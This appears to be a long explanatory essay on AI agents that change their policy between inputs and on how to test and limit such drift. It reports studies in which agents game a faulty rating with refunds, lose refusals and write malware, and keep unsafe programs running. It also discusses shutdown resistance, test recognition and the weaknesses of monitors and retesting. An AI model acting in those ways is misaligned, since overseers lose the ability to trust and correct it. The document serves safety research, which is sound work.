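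In another memory experiment, researchers gave seven models written records in which a bad action had usually earned high ratings. High ratings went to refunds in a customer-service agent's records, and to reassuring people rather than sending them to hospital in a medical agent's. The models never behaved unsafely without the records, but did so in 71.8% of cases on average with them. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose unsafely in 39 of 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. The medical agent once advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers supplied the records as new data and designed them to mislead, so these rates don't measure how often agents would mislead themselves.

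Agents can also save tools that later prove unsafe. For instance, a tool for unpacking archives may work well until someone supplies an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Shao and colleagues had eight models write a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a riskier task where the tool might be useful. The models acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the 25 cases. The second task was a new input, but the saved tool could already have had the weakness.

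In a separate test, six models had to turn outside software into tools without knowing that it contained malicious code. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time, but 69% of the time when instructed to check for safety. This is mainly evidence about trusting strangers' code, and an agent can't receive such code between inputs.

The workflow experiment needed no new data once it had practice problems and tests for them. Over 20 rounds, the system found that it solved more programming problems by writing three answers and choosing among them, and its score rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. When the request was for malicious code, however, the selection step could pick the most complete malicious program. The step looked harmless, and an engineer who read the workflow could easily have approved it.

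### Forgetting safety training or pursuing a faulty score

An agent can become less safe by forgetting its safety training or by optimising for a faulty score. It forgets when training on something else overwrites whatever made it refuse harmful requests, even though nothing rewards unsafe behaviour. A faulty score does reward unsafe behaviour, so the agent learns it as it would any other skill.

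The Absolute Zero results look like forgetting. Shao and colleagues found no harmful content in the exercises, and training did not reward the models for helping with harmful requests. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter coding model to imitate the correct solutions from its self-training, without rewards. Its rate of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reward-based training. The researchers suggest that pressure to optimise might be a primary cause, but imitation gave the model no score to exploit and reduced safe responses more, which is easier to explain as forgetting.

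Self-training doesn't have to damage safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards improved reasoning without making models less safe, and offers a theoretical explanation. This partly conflicts with the results for Absolute Zero, which also used checkable rewards. The two sets of results agree more about training method, since Shao and colleagues also found that reward-based training did less harm than imitation. The starting model and the exercises may matter too, but only a comparison that varies one factor at a time could settle this.

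Developers can counter forgetting by training on examples of safe behaviour. Shao and colleagues briefly trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 safety examples after its self-training. This recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 percentage points it had lost, a difference of only 13 requests out of 400. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary instruction training made Llama models substantially safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests. An agent could use such examples overnight without new data if its developers had already stored them in its record.

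Safety examples are a less reliable remedy for a faulty score. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to favour refunds. The rating was new data, but the agent could have drawn the same conclusion later by replaying its record. More reflection on these ratings would probably strengthen the habit, because refunds did earn high scores. The company would need to change how it rates the agent, or include the cost of refunds in the score.

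In the memory and workflow experiments on malicious code, the notes and the selection step encouraged habits that were useful for ordinary programming, and the agents applied them to harmful requests as well. Neither of the earlier explanations fits this very well, because the weights stayed the same, so the models hadn't forgotten anything, and no score rewarded writing malware. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, and it still solved 60% of the software problems. A similar warning reduced unsafe choices in the experiment with misleading records from 71.8% to 51.4%. These instructions took almost no effort to add, but they didn't restore the original level of safety.

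### Failures that persist after detection

An agent may keep using a policy even after it is found to be unsafe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs to use fewer resources while following the same rules. The programs needed permission to act, for example to read protected data or use a tool. Some rewritten programs stored a permission and checked it again only when its version number changed. These programs passed all the original tests.

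After the models had rewritten the programs over four rounds, the researchers added rules under which a program could lose permission without the version number changing. For example, cancelling one permission could now cancel others that depended on it. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct, as did all the original programs, which checked their permission every time.

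The new rules and tests were inputs, but whether the system recovered depended on how it used its record. In another 48 runs, existing program-evolution software chose which program to run from an archive of scored versions. In 22 of those runs, it kept the same unsafe program through 100 rounds because it still used that program's score from the old tests, even though the archive contained a correct program each time.

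When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores with the new tests, the system chose a correct program in all 48 runs. On independent tests with other combinations of events, three runs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the system kept the old scores. Once the new tests have arrived, updating the scores takes only computation, so an agent could do it between inputs.

An unsafe program can also stay in use when neither the rules nor the tests have changed. Zhang and colleagues had GPT and Sonnet each propose two repairs for each of 42 programs that had already failed. Both of GPT's repairs failed for six programs, and both of Sonnet's failed for eight. In those 14 cases, a system that keeps its current program when no repair passes would go on running one that had just failed its tests. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14.

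Recovery also depended on which program the models edited. Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, the three models that produced the 42 failures, had six rounds to repair them. Fourteen programs remained unsafe when the models edited the failed versions, but only one did when they started again from the originals. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral repaired its programs either way. GPT and Sonnet left few failures with either approach, but their programs could still act unsafely during the repairs.

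The programs could be kept safe and still use fewer resources. In the main experiment, systems that ran the full set of tests from the start ended with fully correct programs that used on average over 43% fewer resources to run than the originals, excluding those used for testing. So did systems that could go back to an earlier program if it passed the current tests. In all these experiments, however, the researchers had written down the rules and supplied a correct program to start from. The warehouse robot may have neither for decisions such as how close it can pass behind a worker.

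## General capability learning as the wider risk factor

In these experiments, agents became less safe whether or not they learned from new data. The coding agent that stopped refusing many requests for malware had built its notes from 50 new software problems, while the Absolute Zero models trained only on exercises they had invented. Improving without new data may therefore be one form of a wider risk, general capability learning, which means acquiring skills across many domains, with or without new data.

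### Four kinds of learner

Learners differ in how wide a range of skills they can acquire and in whether they need new data to do it. The two properties can vary separately:

| | Needs new data | Improves without new data |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Models that predict when factory machines need maintenance | AlphaZero |
| General | A deployed agent that learns from every job it does | Mathematicians locked in a building |

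AlphaZero became stronger than the best existing programs without any outside data. But however long it trained, it could only choose legal moves in a board game, so the worst a surprising move could do was lose the game. The warehouse robot's overnight route-finding belongs in the same category. Its surprises matter more than AlphaZero's because it moves among people, but computing overnight will not teach it to do anything other than navigate.

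The maintenance models are just as limited, though they learn from a stream of new data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines models at Bosch that had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Training on a new configuration can make such a model worse at predicting failures on the older ones, which are still in production. Methods designed to limit this forgetting reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. When these models are wrong, a machine breaks down unexpectedly or gets a service it didn't need.

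A general learner can go wrong in more ways than a narrow one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) points out that a single model that keeps learning could in theory master every job in the digital world. Suppose a company installs such an agent to answer customers' questions, and within a year it has also learned to keep the accounts, write software and persuade reluctant colleagues. Its safety tests covered only answering customers' questions. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in the article, warns that tests done before this kind of learning may no longer be valid.

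The remaining cell has a human example because the closest AI systems, language models that train on their own answers, tend to level off or collapse. The example makes learning without new data look easier than it usually is, because mathematics needs less data than almost any other subject. Biologists locked in the same building would reanalyse their old results for a while and then need a laboratory. The mathematicians are general learners because they could have spent the month on law or military strategy, using much the same abilities.

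Comparing the cells suggests that how much can go wrong depends more on the agent's generality than on the absence of new data. AlphaZero and the maintenance models improve in very different ways, but the possible damage is limited in both cases. A general learner can acquire kinds of action that nobody considered when testing it, whether it learns them from customers or works them out alone. The absence of new data mainly affects who could notice or correct the change.

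Generality matters for risk because it tends to bring more ways of affecting the world, but a narrow skill in a dangerous field can do that too. A narrow program that designed viruses would be more dangerous than a general assistant that could only draft letters.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes describes general learning as generating ideas, selecting the better ones and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. Evolution does this with inherited traits, and science does it with theories. On this view, an AI is general if it can work out how to do things it doesn't yet know how to do, however much it already knows.

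The robot has all three ingredients in a small way. It generates routes, selects the faster ones and stores them. But once it has found the fastest route to every stop, it has nothing left to add. Byrnes means open-ended accumulation, as in mathematics, where answering one question usually raises others.

A system that only generates ideas can still be useful if people select among them, which is how Byrnes thought people were using language models when he wrote. He warns that without selection, the output can turn into a growing pile of nonsense, such as misleading AI-made pictures in search results.

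Selection can rely on new evidence from outside or on internal discernment, which is all the locked-in mathematicians have. Evolution uses only outside evidence, so it needs an enormous number of trials. Most human research uses both. Byrnes cites Alexander Grothendieck, who felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas faster, but whose exceptional discernment let him rebuild the foundations of much of modern mathematics. Byrnes also stresses that discernment improves with use, even when nobody checks the results. The fixed programs that judge chess games and proofs do not improve with use.

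A cynic in Byrnes's essay objects that fields without outside checks, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made hardly any progress in 50 years. Byrnes replies that this is partly true but much too strong, and that his argument doesn't depend on it, since an AI could combine the three ingredients using either kind of selection. That reply is a fair defence of his wider argument about general learning, but the cynic's point still matters for learning without new data. If discernment achieves little outside mathematics, a general learner that has only its own thoughts to work with won't get very far in most fields. Language models that train on their own votes have so far shown only modest gains in discernment.

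### Whether new data is a bottleneck

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, expects an AI that refines its own training data to hit limits unless it also runs experiments. He compares it to a scientific theory, which can advance only so far in a new field before somebody has to collect data there. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly by seeking out useful data, for example by gathering and analysing biological measurements much faster than human scientists do.

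Pope also says, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that a system can learn by itself only where it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. This condition is stricter than a positive generation–verification gap.

Byrnes agrees that learners need some such gap but thinks Pope neglects how the judge itself can improve. He also rejects the idea that data is the bottleneck. He compares outside evidence in research to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because somebody has to decide which measurements are worth making and what they mean. Some scientists get far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Byrnes therefore calls it nonsense to gauge how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting the datasets it has gathered and the computation used to train it.

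Suppose one of 1,024 batteries is faulty, and a single test can reveal whether any chosen group contains it. An agent that tests the batteries one by one needs about 512 tests on average. An agent that tests half of the remaining batteries each time needs exactly ten. Nine tests can't guarantee finding the faulty battery, because they have only 512 possible combinations of results.

Better thinking has cut the data needed by a factor of about 50, so the number of tests would be a very poor measure of what the second agent can do. But some data is still necessary, and an agent that isn't allowed to run any tests will never find the battery. Pope and Byrnes in effect disagree about how much more data today's research uses than the minimum it needs. The difference probably varies a great deal between fields, and neither of them measures it.

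### Whether today's models accumulate what they work out

In January 2025, Byrnes claimed that publicly available models did not have the three ingredients to any significant degree, because the results of their selection didn't accumulate. A person who realises that a belief is false can drop it permanently, and textbook authors can remove a mistake from the next edition. A language model could notice a mistake halfway through an answer, but it lost the correction when the conversation ended. Byrnes acknowledged that AI was changing quickly and his claim might already be out of date.

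Part of the claim is now out of date. Claude's corrected note about Mt. Moon, for example, was still there in the next session. Developers have changed less about the weights. *Transformer* reported in January 2026 that a frontier model's weights stay frozen after release and that its memories sit in a separate database. Google had presented designs in which parts of the network keep updating, but one of its experimental models, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the design probably just reduced forgetting a little. In July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) still described the field as largely treating continual learning as managing a model's context.

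Notes are an imperfect substitute for learning, but *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that they will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at handling them. It also reports that the model Kimi K2.5 gave too much weight to notes at the start of its context window. Given an irrelevant note about an apple, Kimi always found a way to mention it, whereas Claude ignored the note.

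Byrnes does not accept notes as real accumulation. In the discussion under his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a language model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, but whose context window contains several textbooks on it. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

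His reason is that a model computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another, so a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors. A student's brain changes as she reads, but the model's weights stay the same, so it has to work out the concepts from scratch for each token. It therefore can't understand its own notes any better than the textbooks.

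One participant replies that every token the model writes carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so a 100-layer model can perform up to 100,000 sequential steps of computation while writing 1,000 tokens. The participant adds that the model could learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answers that such an explanation would be another textbook, which the model would still have to understand in a single pass. Another participant mentions Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana that quickly turns a document into a small set of additional weights. Byrnes doesn't think this qualifies either.

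According to Byrnes, nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, which would test his claim directly. The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion, that notes can preserve a correction when the model already has the necessary concepts, as Claude had those of east and west, but may not be enough when the concepts are entirely new to it. An agent can still behave in unforeseen ways without new concepts. The robot's merged rule, "avoid disturbing people", used only words it already understood.

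The distinction may also matter less in future. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly think, which would affect safety research that assumes frozen weights.

### Changes of situation that an agent brings about

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training or testing and those in which it later acts. Usually something outside the agent causes the shift, as when warehouse staff move the shelves. But an agent can also cause one by changing its own behaviour. When the robot starts to drive through the bay, it meets packers who were never on its old route, even though nothing else in the building has changed.

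Byrnes illustrates such self-generated shifts with a story about Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs human beings and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago. Among other things, she gives them a taste for sugar, which leads them to eat well given the foods around them. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptive pills and drugs that suppress the appetite she designed. Her humans have much the same brains and drives as before, but they have invented options she never considered. A change of climate had sometimes upset Ev's plans for other animals, but humans changed their environment themselves and are still changing it.

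An agent can produce part of this shift just by thinking. When it has a new idea for doing its job, it has to use its values to rank an option that played no part in its training. Byrnes argues that this problem recurs for a general learner because each round of ideas makes further ideas possible. He accepts one important objection, that people can supervise their AI systems, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years.

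Pope denies that human history is an example of a trained system meeting new situations. A modern person's brain has learned from modern surroundings since birth, so Pope compares ancient and modern people to separate training runs. This is a good objection to treating humans as a system trained in one environment and used in another. It is less reassuring about an agent that never stops learning, because that agent is also still in training, partly on material it produces itself.

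Pope considers two routes to rapid progress, AI that helps with AI research and AI that refines its own training data, and he regards the second as riskier. An AI that repeatedly refines its training data could enter "strange feedback loops" that lead it away from human-compatible values. He thinks the risk is manageable because training an action in one circumstance mainly encourages similar actions in similar circumstances, but he is less confident about indirect effects over many rounds. Pope and Byrnes therefore disagree less about self-generated change than their dispute about evolution suggests.

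### Whether alignment keeps up with capabilities

An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. Its alignment generalises if it still does so in situations unlike those in its training, and its capabilities generalise if it remains competent there. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that capabilities will generalise further than alignment.

Soares assumes that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, since they all concern the same world and the same logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Byrnes, writes that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs. Soares also assumes that nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. Two systems can predict the world equally well but have different goals, and a goal that fits every training example may differ from the intended one in other situations.

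Soares also predicts that a system will at some point start to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that the difference between its goal and the intended one will become apparent. He calls this the sharp left turn. By then, the system will also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can pursue almost any goal better while running. Soares says that none of this requires recursive self-improvement.

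*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the related argument that neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps competent behaviour carry over to new situations much more than it helps aligned behaviour. The main difficulty is not that the AI is confused about what its supervisors want.

Soares's prediction of a sudden turn is the weakest step in his argument, because he supports it mostly with one historical case, the evolution of humans. His premise about goals also overlooks that people can correct an agent. If the robot interrupts the packers, they complain and an engineer changes its score. Nobody complains while the robot computes overnight, so the premise fits an agent improving alone better than one under constant supervision. Soares admits that his view is hard to test in advance, because most of the evidence he expects to give early warning is already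 available. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, though he can't specify the levels.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse. His main premise is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers often build a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs during training, by adding a small component to a much larger network. Millidge also assumes that language models learn human values along with everything else, because people write so much about their values, and that a system in doubt about an outcome can treat it as bad. Byrnes sums up the idea by saying that he has no idea how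 to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one.

Millidge's argument is weakest in moving from good judgement to good action. Soares accepts that language models can answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, but considers this little evidence either way. A robot may predict perfectly that the packers will object and still drive past them if its score depends only on time. Caution under uncertainty also helps only if the system can detect its own uncertainty.

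Millidge adds that if developers train a policy directly against a less powerful reward model, the policy can find flaws in that model. An agent that spends all night searching for plans that its evaluator scores highly could find flaws in the evaluator in the same way.

Pope disputes the historical case. In most animals, whatever an individual learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Human culture lets people pass on what they learn as well. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection makes one per generation. Even if each generation passes on only a ten-thousandth of what it learns, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't throw away nearly all of a system's learning, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap.

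The figure of 100,000 depends on the assumption that one update in a brain is worth about as much as one generation of selection. A reader of Pope's essay also points out that humans made another great leap when they took up farming, long after they had culture. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard is too strict, because ignoring every past case whose mechanism we understand and cannot apply directly to AI would rule out most arguments from past cases.

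A language agent that loses everything at the end of a session is somewhat like an animal whose learning dies with it, a similarity that Pope's comparison leaves out. A lasting memory plays the role of culture. The possible leap would probably still be far smaller than the human one, because the model has already had an enormous amount of training. If a year of sessions took ten times as much computation as that training, keeping everything they produced would increase the total about elevenfold, far less than 100,000-fold.

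Pope expects alignment methods to survive improvements in capability. He lists eight such methods and 11 recent advances, and predicts no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, he expects training on human feedback to keep working after a change in a network's design, with some ordinary engineering. He urges researchers to test this prediction. Its main weakness here is that people made all those advances and could check the results before release, so it tells us less about an agent that changes its own policy after release.

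The experimental evidence so far does not settle the dispute. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested an extra stage of training on documents about aligned or misaligned behaviour. The documents affected the model's alignment in situations close to that training, but the effect faded in less similar ones. In more realistic tests, the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. This counts against assuming that alignment will spread by itself. But the effect of the misaligned documents faded too, so the result does not show that harmful tendencies generalise better than good ones. OpenAI describes these as early negative results, and they concern one model and one way of training.

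The Absolute Zero models are more directly relevant to self-improvement. After practising only on code, the 7-billion-parameter coding model was better at mathematics but almost never refused to write malicious programs. Its capabilities spread to a new domain while part of its safety training failed, as Soares would expect. But brief safety training recovered most of what a related model had lost on another test, which fits Pope's confidence in ordinary engineering. Code and mathematics are also closely related, so this is a much smaller jump than a sudden mastery of bioengineering.

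Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people follow every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, and the optimistic view is plausible. If the AI generates, selects and accumulates ideas alone, its good motives have to survive repeated changes in what it knows and can do. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about that case but does not consider failure certain.

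### What the absence of data changes

An agent that doesn't need new data can improve as fast as its computers allow. The robot makes 40 trips a day to the dock. If it can replay 1,000 trips a second, it will replay 28.8 million in an eight-hour night, or 720,000 for each real trip. It will learn nothing from most of these replays, but it doesn't have to wait for orders. Its policy may therefore change more overnight than in weeks of driving.

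The developers also have no incoming data to inspect. They can screen customers' messages before the agent learns from them, but at night it works on notes and exercises that it writes itself. Developers can read these too if the system saves them, though removing the suspicious ones may not be enough. In a summary of a podcast interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi warns that when one model trains on another's outputs, unwanted traits could survive in subtle patterns after somebody removes the visibly problematic examples. The same may well apply to a model that trains on its own outputs.

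Outside corrections are rarer as well, since no blocked aisle or angry packer can show the robot its mistake until morning.

An isolated agent is, however, safe from new hostile inputs. Transformer notes that if a model updated its weights after every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Isolation only blocks inputs while it lasts. A hostile message that arrived in the afternoon is already in the record by evening, and the agent may turn it into a general rule overnight.

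The isolated agent also can't obtain new facts, which can make its plans worse but limits the harm it can do. For example, an agent trying to manipulate someone will do better if it can see how that person reacts. So if two agents are equally general and start from the same record, the one that receives new data has more ways to become dangerous, but people have fewer chances to notice and correct a change in the isolated one.

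Like the robot, most useful agents will probably alternate between the two conditions, collecting data while they work and processing it when they are idle.

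## Testing and limiting a policy that changes after its test

A safety test gives evidence about one fixed policy in a sample of situations. Suppose inspectors watch the warehouse robot make 300 trips, and it never comes too close to anybody. If it came too close on 1% of its trips, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 without an incident. The inspectors can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, as long as the robot keeps the same policy and its later trips resemble the ones they watched.

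An update between inputs breaks the first condition, and also the second if it causes a distribution shift. The inspectors' figure is still correct for the policy they tested, but they have no figure for the one now running. The accumulated difference between the two policies is called drift.

### How evaluations expire

Suppose each night's update has an independent 1% chance of changing the robot's behaviour in a way the inspectors would care about. The chance of at least one such change in 90 nights is:

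1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

This holds even if no user has sent the robot anything. The chance passes 50% on the 69th night. Inspectors who accept at most a 10% chance of an untested change would have to repeat the test every ten nights. In a fleet of 1,000 such robots, about ten would change on an average night.

The 1% is an assumption, and real nights are not independent, because a robot that has already worked through its logs has less left to discover. If the nightly chance halved every 30 nights, the 90-night figure would fall to about 32%, although new trips would keep adding material to work on. Some of the changes would also be improvements.

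The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) argues that safety evaluations stop being valid when a model learns from its users. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, it could learn techniques for exploiting software flaws from security researchers with legitimate questions. It could also start refusing less often, because users who object to a refusal usually have good reasons, and it could learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

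All these changes begin with messages from people, but similar ones could happen without new messages. Like the Absolute Zero models, CodeBot could gain skills and lose some of its refusals by training on exercises it set itself. CodeBot would need to have seen some tests to recognise them, but if old test sessions were still in its record, it could work out overnight what they had in common. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy of CodeBot and then deleting the copy.

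The essay says that CodeBot's evaluation becomes less reliable over time, because every interaction could change the model. An agent that improves between inputs can also change through computation alone, so testers have to count computation as well as interactions. A robot left on its charger over a two-week holiday could complete 14 updates without any interactions.

The essay excludes memory from its argument because an operator can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. This is a good reason to prefer notes to weight changes, but rewriting notes can also make a test out of date, as Claude's corrected note about Mt. Moon would have done.

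### From frozen systems to changing weights

Pacchiardi and colleagues do include memory. Their three levels of continual learning, CL1 to CL3, all leave room for some change without new input:

| Grade | What can change after release | What could change overnight without new input |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Nothing |
| CL1, in-context | The contents of the context window, until the session ends | The agent adds its own reasoning to a window that stays open |
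| CL2, storage-based | An external store that lasts from session to session | The robot rewrites its notes or its list of routes |
| CL3, parameter-based | The weights or other parameters | The robot trains its network on replayed trips |

Fazl Barez wrote the Oxford essay and also co-authored the work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, so the two are not independent support for the same view. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that evaluators would ideally test a system after every change, but they consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and differently for each user. They propose studying how behaviour develops over time instead. Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long periods of simulated use, pausing the learning at regular intervals to run tests. They would use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change,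 given its current state and likely inputs.

Such forecasts could fail for two reasons. The system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather. Or it may have several patterns of behaviour that it can settle into and rarely leave. Every simulated copy might then settle into a harmless pattern, while an unusual sequence of events leads a deployed copy into a dangerous one.

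The framework mostly concerns learning from experience, though it allows a system's own reflections to serve as feedback. Forecasting is easier in one respect when there is no new input, because testers who have the robot's record and random numbers can repeat tonight's update exactly. Chaos doesn't affect an exact repeat, but it does matter if the testers use a simulated record or want to forecast beyond the next day's orders.

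### Freezing the policy and limiting drift

An operator can prevent drift by freezing the policy. If the robot's weights, notes and stored routes are read-only, it can think about an order but can't keep its conclusions. Freezing also prevents improvements. If the robot stays on the ten-minute route instead of switching to the seven-minute one, it loses two hours a day over 40 trips. Incomplete freezing doesn't prevent drift, for example if the operator locks the weights but leaves the notes writable. Even a fully frozen policy can become unsafe if the building changes.

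A less strict option is to limit how far the policy may drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed its tests, with an automatic retest if it goes too far. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, gives one simple measure of change between consecutive versions:

D = probability that the two versions choose different types of outcome for the same request

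The types of outcome include answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person and authorising an action. If 12 of 1,000 stored requests get a different type of outcome after an update, D is about 1.2%, and reviewers know which 12 to inspect. D doesn't show whether the changes are improvements. It also doesn't count changes in what an answer says, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

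A drift limit should compare the current policy with the tested one, rather than with the previous night's. If the limit let 1% of outcomes change each night, as many as 90% could differ from the tested policy's after 90 nights. Any limit will block some good updates, and a policy can stay within it on stored requests but behave very differently in new situations. Limiting the change in the weights doesn't prevent this, because a small change in the weights can reverse a choice.

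The Oxford essay expresses hope that researchers will eventually be able to monitor the mechanisms inside a model. If they knew, for example, which 50 internal features made the model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update, perhaps before the model's behaviour changed. There are not yet mature methods for tracking such features as a model learns.

Operators can also limit idle computation. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose stopping a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. An idle agent accumulates no experience, so the limit has to apply to computation instead. It should cover all computation since the last test, because a nightly limit may only delay a change. With the learning rate of one half used earlier, the robot switched routes on its fourth pass through the logs. If it is allowed three passes a night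 and keeps its estimates between nights, it will switch on the second night. A tighter limit gives testers more time but leaves more improvements undiscovered.

### Retesting after every update

Developers usually test before a release, but they can also test after every update. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking safety when a system adopts a change and again when it uses the result.

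Updates that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, one note might send the robot through the packing area, and another might have it keep its speed up on short legs of its route. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a safeguard that replays every stored test case with all the current rules in force. An agent fails if any earlier case gets worse by a set amount on any measure, even if it does better elsewhere. According to the paper, this safeguard covers only the situations the tests include and what they measure, which in this case was task performance. It also depends on how reliable the evaluator is.

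Retesting can be slow. At ten minutes each, 500 real trips would take the robot 83 hours, far longer than the time between closing and opening. A simulator would be faster, but if it uses the robot's own world model, the test will contain the same errors that distorted the update. Even 500 randomly chosen test situations have only a 39% chance of including one that occurs once in a thousand.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the tests used to select an agent's updates agreed with its results on new tasks only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Accepting updates more cautiously made regressions less common but didn't make judgements about updates more accurate. It also had a drawback after a rule changed, because rejecting an update could leave the agent with the old rule.

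Frequent testing also gives unsafe updates more chances to pass. Suppose a test misses 5% of unsafe updates, and the agent proposes a different unsafe update every night until one passes. If the errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that the test will accept one within 90 nights. Developers should therefore count rejected updates and stop the process if there are many.

### Reading and approving changes

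Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend readable memory as one of several layers of protection. Reading it takes time, and some skills are hard to put into words. Its main weakness, as Tallam pointed out, is that readers may not know how a note will affect the agent's decisions.

An operator can also require a person to approve each update before it takes effect, as Anthropic allows with dreaming. The previous policy stays in use until then, so a slow reviewer delays improvements but doesn't expose anyone to an untested policy. If 1,000 robots each propose an update every night and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 50 hours of work a day. Reviewers may also approve a dangerous change that looks harmless, like the workflow step that ended up selecting malicious programs. Showing them how the agent's actions would change, as well as the edited text, would help them catch some such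 changes.

### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback replaces a faulty policy with an earlier one. It requires stored versions and a way to detect the fault, and it discards any good changes made since the earlier version. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback on upgraded agents with simulated or physical bodies by introducing sensor noise, delayed movements and other disturbances. On average, 79.6% of rollback attempts succeeded, with a margin of 6.2 percentage points. Afterwards, the agents rarely continued unsafe behaviour but regained only part of their earlier task success. The test covered upgrades to agents' abilities, so the success rate may differ for overnight policy updates.

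Rollback must restore everything that stores the policy, including memories, which Tallam's partial restoration left in place. Even a full restoration may not last. If the robot goes back to Monday's policy with the same record, update procedure and random numbers, the next night's computation will produce the same faulty policy. The operator must also correct the record, change the procedure or turn off updates. Rollback can't undo anything the robot did before someone noticed the fault.

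### Separating fixed parts from changeable ones

Developers can let an agent change some parts of itself and lock the rest. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) tests this approach with personal assistants. An update may edit only named blocks of the prompt, while the model's weights and the code that runs the model stay fixed. Each proposed edit has to pass safety and usefulness checks before it replaces the current version, and failures guide repairs. The experiments used edits prepared in advance, which separates the quality of the checks from that of the proposals but doesn't show how well the checks would handle edits that an agent wrote for itself.

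For the robot, a fixed program could reject any route that enters a forbidden area or exceeds a speed limit, however highly the route-finder ranks it. The robot might miss some faster routes, and the designer has to know in advance what to forbid. If the packers move to another part of the building, the program will still block their old area and leave the new one unprotected. Keeping the limits separate from the policy is also harder inside a neural network because, as the Oxford essay points out, the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training.

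Combining safeguards reduces the risk, but by less if they miss the same faults. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance each night of changing in an unsafe way, tests stop 70% of unsafe changes, and reviewers stop half of the rest. The chance that an unsafe change gets through falls to 0.15% a night, and the chance that at least one gets through in 90 nights falls from 60% to 13%. If the reviewers rely on the test results and approve everything that passes, the 90-night chance is 24%.

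### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains this definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

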